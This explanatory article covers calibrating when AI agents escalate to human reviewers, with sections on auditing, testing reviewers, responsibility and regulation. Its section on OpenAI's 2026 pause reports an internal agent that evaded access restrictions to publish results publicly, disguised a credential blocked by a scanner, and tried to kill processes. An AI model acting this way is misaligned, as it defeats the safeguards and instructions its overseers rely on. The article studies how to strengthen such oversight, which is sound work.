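The method comes with a guarantee that needs no assumptions about the data. If the firm escalates everything, the agent can't make an error alone, so the share can never rise much above 100%. Every error pushes it up, so errors can't keep outnumbering what the correct cases cancel. Applied to invoices with a starting share of 10%, the argument limits the average error rate among audited payments as follows:

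| Step size | Effect of one error on the share escalated | Highest possible average after one week (450 audits) | After one year (23,400 audits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +4.95 points | 5.2% | 1.08% |
| 0.005 | +0.495 points | 41% | 1.8% |

The steadier setting guarantees almost nothing in the first week. These are worst-case figures, and the real average will usually be much closer to 1%, but a firm that needs assurance from the first day can't get it from this formula.

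The guarantee also doesn't apply to any single case. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the standard conformal guarantee because it holds only on average over the stream of data. The agent could meet a 1% target while getting every domestic invoice right and one foreign invoice in ten wrong, or while making all its errors in March. The formula also counts a $20 error the same as a $20,000 error, so it can't replace separate thresholds for different actions.

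The formula adjusts the share of cases escalated to meet whatever error rate the firm chooses, even a wasteful one. In the invoice example, the cheapest policy escalates 10% of invoices and leaves an error rate of 0.78%. With a target of 1%, the formula would settle at escalating about 6.7% and cost the firm an extra $2,000 a week. If the agent's error rate stays below the target for months, the calculated share can also fall far below zero, and it would then take many errors to bring it back up. Setting a floor on the share prevents this without weakening the limit on errors.

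Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on 12 stocks. It predicted a range for how much each price would swing from day to day, and the target was for 90% of the ranges to contain the actual value. They chose four stocks to display, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, because a fixed method clearly failed on them. The adaptive method stayed close to 90% on these and did well on the other eight. But the right answer is available from market data every day, while a firm learns whether a payment was right only if someone checks.

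### Correcting for what nobody checked

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to this problem. A person reviews every case below the threshold and a random sample of those above it, say 5%, before those decisions take effect. For every error that a 5% spot-check finds, an average of 19 others go unchecked. One version of the paper's rule therefore raises the threshold by *η*(19 − *α*) after a spot-check finds an error, and lowers it by *ηα* after every other case, including the unchecked ones.

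Suppose the firm accepts unreviewed errors on 1% of all invoices and uses a step of 0.001. When a spot-check finds an error, the threshold rises from 0.96 to 0.979. It returns to 0.96 after 1,899 invoices with no further error found, which is about a day's work. After a year of 10,000 invoices a week, the guarantee limits the expected share of invoices with unreviewed errors to 1.2%.

Their main version is stricter and limits the share of the AI's errors that escape review. In the invoice example, the agent makes 222 errors a week before review, and about 67 of them, or 30%, escape both the queue and the spot-checks. To let through only 10%, the firm would have to catch 200 of the 222. If a better model halved the number of errors, the firm would still have to catch 90% of them. This goal makes sense when a single missed error is serious. For ordinary payments, it is more useful to limit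 missed errors as a share of all invoices, because the firm can then review less as the agent improves.

Gibbs and colleagues tested three methods on AI responses to harmful requests. GPT-5.4 rated each response safe or unsafe eight times, and the share of safe ratings served as its confidence. On a set of 7,040 responses, the share of unsafe ones that escaped review stayed close to the target. On a smaller set, which included attempts to fool automated judges, two of the three methods slightly exceeded the target.

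They also prove that, with any method of this kind, if a firm wants to review as few cases as possible, the gap between its results and the ideal can shrink no faster than the cube root of the number of decisions grows. Halving the gap takes eight times as many decisions, compared with four times in most statistical problems. Progress is slower because the firm sees errors only in the cases it reviews.

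The method assumes the auditors are always right. If they notice only 80% of the errors in front of them, a measured error rate of 1% means a true rate of 1.25%, and the threshold settles too low. The firm can plant errors to measure how many the auditors miss, then correct for this.

Some systems learn only from the cases they pass on. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) describes a system that combines a small model, a large model and a human expert, with thresholds that change after each batch of human answers. The system did better over time than a single model in three of four tests. But it gets no feedback on the answers it gives without a person, so it could become overconfident without any sign of it. The learner in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* occasionally picks an available option at random, which gives it current data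 as reviewers join, leave or get worse. Random choices are acceptable for low-stakes questions, but a firm shouldn't let an agent pay a doubtful invoice to gather data. Random audits provide similar information, though each audit requires a review.

### Robots with an intervention budget

In robotics, some researchers fix the number of interruptions instead of the error rate. In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained robots to copy a person who can take over when the robot asks. The user chooses an *intervention budget*, such as requests on 1% of time steps. The robot scores each situation for novelty (how far it differs from the demonstrations) and for risk (how likely the robot is to fail). With a 1% budget, it requests help when either score is higher than in 99% of the situations it has met before. The user can therefore set the budget without knowing what a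 particular risk score, such as 0.7, means.

Control returns to the robot only when its risk is below the median and its proposed action is close to the person's. The stricter test for giving control back prevents rapid switching, as the two thermostat settings do. The task was to thread a ring over a peg in a simulator, and the table compares the budgeted robot with one whose human teacher chose when to step in:

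| | Budgeted robot | Human chose when to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per training run | 0.88 | 1.49 |
| Human actions per training run | 43.6 | 20.3 |
| Later success without help | 73 of 100 | 57 of 100 |
| Later success with help | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The budget limited how often the robot interrupted but not how long each interruption lasted, and the person ended up doing twice as much work in training. The robot also exceeded the budget, requesting help on nearly 2% of steps (1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk), because each test had its own 1% limit. Hoque and colleagues argue that the number of switches matters most when switching is slow or disruptive. In a small study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With the budgeted method, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks and the players found 33 pairs, compared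 with 5.1 tasks and 21 pairs with the next best method.

A budget limits the reviewer's workload but doesn't control the error rate. If the invoice agent's errors tripled, a 10% budget would still send the accountants only 10% of invoices. An error target controls the error rate, but the review queue grows as the agent gets worse. A firm can combine them by setting the threshold to meet the error target and using the budget as an alarm. If meeting the target requires more reviews than the accountants can handle, the agent should take on less work until someone finds out why.

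Saketos and colleagues instead lower the threshold as the backlog grows. This is reasonable when many invoices happen to arrive at once, but dangerous when the backlog exists because the agent has started to fail, unless the system's accuracy estimates already reflect the failures.

### When to discard old evidence

An audit record describes the agent that produced it. Suppose auditors have checked 20,000 payments by the old model and found 100 errors, a rate of 0.5%. The firm installs a new version, and the next 200 audits turn up six errors. Pooling all the audits gives a rate of 0.52%, almost the same as before, but the new model's own rate is 3%. The formula for blending a new accountant's record with the team's can also blend the new model's record with the old one's. If the old record counts for only 100 cases, the estimated error rate for the new model is 2.2%.

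A new version of a model can also escalate more or less readily than the last. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models' implicit thresholds differed widely, even within one model family. A model's threshold was largely unrelated to its estimate of its own accuracy, so a firm has to measure both again for each new version.

Waiting for errors to push up an adaptive threshold, instead of resetting it for a new model, can be expensive. If the new model gets 3% of its 9,000 payments wrong, the auditors take about three days to find eight errors. By then the model has made about 160 wrong payments, which cost the firm $32,000. Having accountants review the new model's first 300 payments before release costs $2,400, and they would find about nine errors at a 3% rate, compared with two at the old rate. This review is worth paying for if the chance of such a decline in accuracy is more than roughly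 one in ten.

New tools require a narrower reset. If the agent can now edit supplier records, its history of correct payments is weak evidence that it will edit those records correctly, so the edits start at the suggestion stage. Payments also need a new trial if the agent can now pay an account it has just changed.

Changed inputs are harder to notice, since nobody announces them. The firm may buy a company in Portugal, or a large supplier may redesign its invoices. The distribution of confidence scores can reveal a change before anyone has checked a case. With 10,000 invoices a week, the share scoring below 0.96 should stay within about a percentage point of 10%, so a jump to 18% means something has changed. Stable scores are weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because a model can be just as confident about invoices it misreads.

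The standard of correctness can shift as well. In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024), Zhao, Simmons and colleagues taught a robot arm to wipe a surface in straight lines, and then the person guiding it switched to a zigzag. The robot updated its uncertainty whenever the person gave feedback, dividing each adjustment by the chance of receiving feedback at that moment, a correction also described in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (2025). The robot's uncertainty rose, and it requested more help than a robot using an older method. Similarly, when a firm adopts a new expenses policy, an agent that still follows last year's rules starts making mistakes.

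Some evidence remains valid after a reset. The accountants' own error rates and the costs don't depend on the agent's version. The firm can also reuse invoices with known answers, running the new model on thousands of them before letting it pay anything. Testing on old cases works less well for an agent that takes many steps, because its actions change what it sees next.

### Tighten fast, loosen slowly

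A firm will correct a threshold that is too high sooner than one that is too low. A high threshold escalates too many invoices, so the accountants see hundreds of correct ones and have evidence for lowering it. When the threshold is too low, the errors are among payments that the AI didn't escalate, most of which nobody checks.

Errors are also stronger evidence than successes. Suppose the firm wants to know whether the agent's error rate is 0.78% or 3%. An error is almost four times as likely at the higher rate, while a correct payment is nearly as likely at either rate. It takes about 60 correct payments to outweigh one error, so a manager who restores an agent's freedom after ten has misread the evidence.

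Tightening adds to the accountants' workload, so the firm should tighten only the class of action that went wrong. If the agent pays a forged invoice from a changed account, invoices from changed accounts should go back to needing approval the same day, but the agent can keep handling supplier queries as before. An ordinary $200 mistake can simply count towards the weekly alarm.

Managers often take a falling override rate, the share of the agent's proposals that reviewers reject or correct, as a reason to loosen. Suppose the rate drops from 6% to 2% over three months. At the start, the agent was wrong on 7.5% of proposals and the accountants caught 80% of the errors. Either of these changes would produce the new figure:

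| | Agent's error rate | Errors the accountants catch | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months ago | 7.5% | 80% | 6% |
| The agent has improved | 2.5% | 80% | 2% |
| The accountants have stopped looking | 7.5% | 27% | 2% |

When accountants correct fewer of the agent's invoices, loosening review is right if the agent has improved but harmful if the accountants have stopped paying attention. If the firm plants 40 wrong invoices in the queue, attentive accountants will catch about 32 and inattentive ones about 11, so even this small test can tell the two apart. The correction rate can also fall because someone raised the threshold, which added easier cases to the queue. GitLab warns that a checkpoint where nobody really checks is worse than none, because it creates false confidence. That is too strong if reviewers still catch a quarter of the errors, but it fairly describes a firm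 that uses their approvals as proof that the agent needs less review.

### OpenAI's pause in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company took away an agent's freedom and then restored part of it. The agent was an internal model that could work on a problem alone for very long periods. OpenAI had tested it before letting a limited group of staff use it under monitoring, but the tests missed some of its later behavior. In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but it got around restrictions on outside access and published them on a public website. In another, it disguised a credential after a security scanner had blocked it.

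OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to keep to its instructions during long tasks, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that evaluates the whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. One miss was a command to shut down every process the model was allowed to stop, which timed out before it ran. Rating it as low severity reflects the outcome rather than what the model attempted. The replay was also a limited test because the model didn't always repeat its earlier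 behaviour. It couldn't measure how well the safeguards catch new kinds of misbehaviour, because the situations came from the same kind of incident that had prompted the safeguards.

In July 2026, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It didn't publish the number of sessions, so outsiders can't judge how strong this evidence is. OpenAI may also have missed some circumvention.

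OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious, then tuned them to interrupt less. Starting strict gave it false alarms to learn from, which a lenient monitor would not have produced. After each alert, a user who wants the task finished still decides whether to let the model continue, and OpenAI does not report how often users do so or how often they are right to.

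## Testing the handover and deciding who answers for it

An accurate model, careful accountants and a sensible threshold can still add up to a poor handover, for example if nobody sees an urgent alert until the next morning. Whoever approves the design should therefore demand results for the software and the people together, and agree on the acceptable limits before the test begins. These are the main measures:

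| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Cases the system handled alone and got wrong ÷ all cases it handled alone |
| Needless escalations | Escalated cases the system would have got right ÷ all escalated cases |
| Reviewer catch rate | Errors the reviewer stopped ÷ errors escalated to the reviewer |
| Wrongly blocked cases | Correct proposals the reviewer blocked ÷ correct proposals escalated |
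| Delay | Minutes from escalation to decision, for the median case and the slowest 5% |
| Takeover quality | For a car, the shortest time to collision (seconds) and the hardest braking (m/s²); for an agent, tasks finished correctly ÷ tasks a person resumed |
| Fallback success | Safe outcomes ÷ occasions when nobody responded |

The first measure depends on audit samples. The second requires the firm to store the software's answer to every escalated case, but many systems discard that answer once a person has decided.

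Percentages can mislead if nobody states what they are a share of, because a vendor and a critic could quote very different figures for the same errors and both be correct. The 70 wrong payments the invoice agent makes at a threshold of 0.96 are 0.78% of the payments it makes alone, but 32% of the 222 errors it would make without review.

The approver also needs the error rate after review:

$$\text{final error rate}=\frac{M+(1-k)U+B}{N}$$

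Here *M* is the number of missed escalations, *U* the number of errors that reach a reviewer, *k* the reviewer's catch rate, *B* the number of correct cases the reviewer blocks, and *N* the total number of cases. In the example, 152 errors reach the accountants. If they catch 80% of these and block no correct payments, about 100 wrong payments remain, or 1%.

### Comparing the team with people alone and software alone

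A final error rate of 1% is good only if the alternatives are worse. This table compares four arrangements, assuming that accountants who handled every invoice would get 1.5% wrong. As before, a review costs $8 and a wrong payment costs $200.

| Arrangement | Reviews | Wrong payments | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 222 | $44,400 |
| Accountants alone | 10,000 | 150 | $110,000 |
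| Software, with 1,000 invoices escalated at random | 1,000 | 204 | $48,800 |
| Software, with the 1,000 least certain invoices escalated | 1,000 | 100 | $28,000 |

The row for random escalation shows how much of the benefit comes from having accountants check any cases at all, rather than from using the confidence score to choose them. If the real system did no better than that row, the firm would save money by switching the reviews off.

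The firm can use the stored answers to calculate how the software would perform alone, without acting on its mistakes. The human baseline is more expensive to measure. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an error rate of 1% from one of 1.5%, the firm would need about 7,700 randomly assigned invoices in each group, and reviewing one group in full would cost about $62,000. Error rates from before the firm installed the software are a cheaper baseline, but the invoices may have changed since.

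Human review can also cost far more than the software it checks. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of an AI customer-service agent in banking. The piece recommends collecting evidence on where checkpoints catch serious problems and where they only add delay, but accepts that a bank may need some checkpoints for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.

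*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from earlier experiments and found that, on average, people and AI systems working together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.07 to 0.39. According to MIT Sloan, the analysis covered 370 results from 106 experiments.

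The average combines opposite effects that matter when choosing a design. When people were better than the AI, combining the two improved on the people's results. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse, presumably because people overruled correct answers or failed to recognise when they should defer. Decision-making tasks tended to show losses, while creating content showed more promise. So a vendor's report that doctors do better with its software than without it doesn't show whether they do better than the software alone.

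These results may not apply to escalation, mainly because in most of the experiments the AI advised a person who then decided every case, whereas an escalating system decides most cases itself. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance, which is too few for a clear result. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before current models. Finally, average performance can hide a rare disaster that a person would have prevented.

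Other studies of divided work have had mixed results. In the German mammography simulation, the radiologist was better than the AI overall and the combination beat both, which fits the pattern. Anthropic's testers caught so few of the dangerous commands that adding the testers to the classifier made almost no difference. In the Swedish screening trial, AI support reduced radiologists' reading without making screening worse, but no group tested the AI alone. A firm can't settle the question from averages over other people's tasks, so it needs its own baselines.

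### Planting errors

Real errors are often too rare, or found too late, for the firm to measure a catch rate from them. It can instead plant cases with a known mistake. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, using software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag.

What the test covers depends on where the firm plants the error. A forged invoice that arrives with the ordinary post tests both the software and the accountants, while one placed directly in the review queue tests only the accountants. Suppose the firm sends 100 forgeries through the whole process. The software escalates 60, and the accountants catch 45 of those. The accountants catch 75% of the forgeries they review, but 55 of the original 100 would have gone through.

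A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If accountants catch 32 of 40 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. A test of that size can detect reviewers who have stopped looking, but it can't reliably rank two accountants with similar results.

Planting too many errors can make reviewers look better than they are, because people miss fewer errors when errors are common. Ten more errors make little difference in a queue of 1,000 invoices that already has 152, but adding ten dangerous commands to a queue of 1,000 that has only one makes them about eleven times as common. The firm should spread the planted errors over many weeks and copy their details from mistakes reviewers missed in the past. It must also make sure a planted payment can't go out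 if someone approves it.

Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. If managers punish people for individual misses, the accountants will probably warn each other about suspicious test invoices, and the catch rate will rise without anyone becoming more careful. In its framework for AI agents, IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight, and planting errors is one of the few direct ways to do them.

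### Unannounced drills

Besides planting errors to test people's judgement, a team can run a drill to check whether someone is available to make the decision. For example, the agent might escalate a simulated urgent database deletion at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The team records when the alert reached someone, when that person opened it, when they decided, and what the agent did in the meantime.

In another drill, the reviewer deliberately doesn't answer, so the team can check the fallback action. The agent should leave the database alone and keep a record that lets someone resume the work on Monday. If 30 such drills all succeed, the team can conclude only that the fallback fails less than about 10% of the time, by the rule of thumb used earlier for error rates. A system that could do serious harm therefore needs many automated tests of its fallback as well as a few drills with people.

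The team should also run a drill for the stop control. An agent that makes two changes a second and takes 15 seconds to stop will make 30 more changes after someone presses the button. Some may leave a file half written, so the team should check the state of the system afterwards as well as how long the agent took to stop.

An unannounced takeover request on a public road could cause a crash, so a carmaker should run these drills in a simulator or on a test track. It can then compare drivers' slowest responses, and what the cars do when nobody responds, with the ten-second wait in Regulation 157.

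### Warning signs in daily use

After launch, the firm will see some problems in its ordinary records before a planned test finds them. Most signs have an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one:

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve nearly 100% of cases | The software is rarely wrong, or people approve without reading | Plant errors and compare review times with the length of each case |
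| The escalation rate is about the same for every type of task | One quota covers everything, or the score doesn't reflect difficulty | Compare error rates and losses for each type |
| Reviewers redo all the work | They don't trust the proposal, or the screen lacks the evidence | Ask what they looked up; compare review time with the time to do the job from scratch |
| Escalations drop sharply after a model update | The model has improved, or has become overconfident | Recheck a random sample of cases it now handles alone |
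| Reviews get quicker as the queue grows | Reviewers are rushing, or the added cases are easy | Measure the catch rate on planted errors at different queue lengths |
| Operators often take over before a request | Requests come too late, or operators distrust the system | Replay the situations without the intervention |
| Two reviewers block very different shares | They see different cases or apply different standards | Give both the same 50 cases |

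Escalating different tasks at the same rate can be a mistake, even though it looks consistent. With the costs used earlier, filing an invoice under a spending category needs a threshold of 0.20, while paying a newly changed bank account needs 0.998. If the agent escalates 10% of both, it is almost certainly wasting reviews on the first and missing errors in the second.

Redoing the work is sometimes right. For example, a firm wants its accountant to phone a supplier about a changed account. But if a routine invoice takes 12 minutes to process from scratch and 11 minutes to review, the software saves only a minute on each one it escalates.

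### Who absorbs the blame

Test results also matter when deciding who is responsible for a failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over it. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the companies behind it.

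One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Operators believed it had closed, and their actions made the accident worse. Another case is the loss of Air France Flight 447, whose crew never identified the stall.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 partly fits her argument. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian. It alerted the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, only 0.2 seconds before it, too late for anyone to take over.

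But Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and the board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

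Elish chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't establish how common it is, and an operator can still be at fault in a badly designed system. But her argument suggests that before blaming a reviewer, a firm should ask whether that person had the time, information, skill and authority to prevent the mistake. Planted errors help answer this. If attentive colleagues caught only a quarter of the planted errors on the same screen, the firm already had evidence that its checkpoint was weak, and it would be unfair to blame the accountant who missed the next error.

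### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes parts of this test a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

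Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or response time, so a firm could train every reviewer and provide a stop button, and the checkpoint could still miss most errors.

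These duties do not apply yet. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts. An agent that pays a firm's suppliers would usually not count as high-risk, so the firm has to choose its own standard.

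Singapore's financial regulator places more of the responsibility on the institution that uses the system. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's draft guidelines (2025) listed human oversight among the controls that banks and insurers should apply in proportion to the risk. The regulator issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* quotes the regulator as saying that institutions "remain accountable for AI used in the services they deliver", including AI from outside suppliers.

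The AI risk management guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) take effect in two phases, in October 2027 and October 2028. Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责* reports that human oversight is part of the second phase. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that the guidelines cover all forms of AI, but that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance AI agents need.

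In July 2026, the regulator and a group of financial and technology companies published a more detailed, voluntary framework for agents called SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime). It puts a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and the resulting action. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI*, software verifies which agent is acting, compares the proposed action with the institution's rules, and then denies it, escalates it, executes it automatically or observes it. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what future guidance will contain.

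### Does escalation make autonomy acceptable?

A pilot scheme in Utah lets an AI agent process prescription renewals for 192 drugs, and a bill in the US Congress would allow AI to qualify as a prescriber. Clinicians who review an AI system's work may have to answer for its mistakes. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs. Three-quarters were physicians, and most respondents came from one university-associated hospital system.

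Few supported AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. It was highest for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% when the patient had no complex conditions and 14% when the patient did.

The survey then described a calibrated agent that escalates to a clinician when its confidence falls below a threshold. About 67% of respondents said they would not permit AI prescribing without this. On a five-point scale on which 3 meant "as safe as an agent that never escalates", respondents gave the calibrated agent an average of 3.71 and an uncalibrated one 2.06. On average, they thought escalation based on unreliable scores was less safe than no escalation, perhaps because it creates false confidence.

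These answers show that clinicians consider escalation necessary, but not that it would make autonomy acceptable to them. Clinicians answered the question about support for AI prescribing before the survey introduced the escalation mechanism, and they weren't asked it again. The 67% may also include people who oppose AI prescribing altogether, because the escalation question had no option for them and the strongest answer was closest to their view.

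Clinicians also wanted different information depending on why the agent was uncertain. If several drugs were defensible, 71% wanted a summary of the options with the agent's confidence in each. If the agent had rarely encountered such a patient, only 37% wanted that summary, and 47% preferred the patient's clinical data with no recommendation. An escalation should therefore include the reason for it, and sometimes it should leave out the agent's recommendation.

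LaRocco and colleagues then described a serious drug reaction and asked who was responsible. On average, respondents assigned more responsibility to the AI company, regulator and hospital than to the clinician and patient. The gap was smallest when the agent had escalated with low confidence and the clinician had agreed with it. The combined average for the clinician and patient understates how much respondents blamed the clinician, because they held the patient least responsible. Respondents' own profession also has a stake in the question, and free-text answers showed that many feared being left with the liability.

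### Who should set the threshold?

LaRocco and colleagues asked who should bear primary responsibility for the threshold, and no option won a majority. About 60% in total chose a regulator, a regulator whose threshold clinicians could adjust, an independent clinical board, or a body representing several interests. Only 5.3% chose the AI company.

The developer has a strong claim to part of the job. It knows how the confidence score works, can test it on far more cases than one hospital has, and can correct a fault for every customer at once. But it doesn't know how many pharmacists are on duty on Sunday night, and it can sell more if its product interrupts people less.

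A *deployer*, such as a hospital or a firm, knows the local costs and can measure its own reviewers' performance. It also controls staffing, which affects how many errors they catch. But it may save money on reviews while patients or customers suffer most of the losses. If the deployer leaves those losses out of *L*, its threshold will be too low even though its arithmetic is right.

A *regulator* can protect people who have no say in the contract, but it should not require the same confidence threshold everywhere, because a stated confidence of 95% can mean 95% accuracy in one system and 80% in another. A limit on harmful prescriptions per 10,000, checked by independent tests, would be harder to meet without keeping harm low. Regulators also react slowly, so someone closer to the system has to be able to tighten the threshold the same day a problem appears.

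Reviewers see problems first and have the professional knowledge to recognise them. But they may want fewer escalations because they are overworked, or more because they fear blame. They should be able to stop the system and demand more escalations without a manager's permission, but changes that reduce oversight should need someone else's approval.

The most workable division is probably for the regulator to set limits on harm, the developer to prove that the scores are reliable under stated conditions, and the deployer to set the threshold within those limits. Responsibility for a harmful prescription could then depend on which part failed:

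| What the records show | Who mainly answers for it |
|---|---|
| The agent stated 99% confidence, but such prescriptions were right only 90% of the time under the conditions the developer had tested | Developer |
| The hospital doubled the queue, and clinicians had 20 seconds for each case | Deployer |
| The regulator approved the system without asking for evidence on missed escalations | Regulator, together with the developer |
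| The clinician had enough time and clear information, and approved the drug despite a recorded allergy | Reviewer |

This is a proposal about fairness, and courts in different countries may divide liability differently. Several parties can also be at fault, as in Tempe.

None of the parties can make a fair case without records. For each escalation, the deployer should keep the confidence score, the threshold, the software version, the information on the reviewer's screen, the queue length and the time the reviewer took. The EU's AI Act generally requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. A patient may complain a year after the prescription, so a hospital that deletes its logs after six months may have only a clinician's signature to show who decided.
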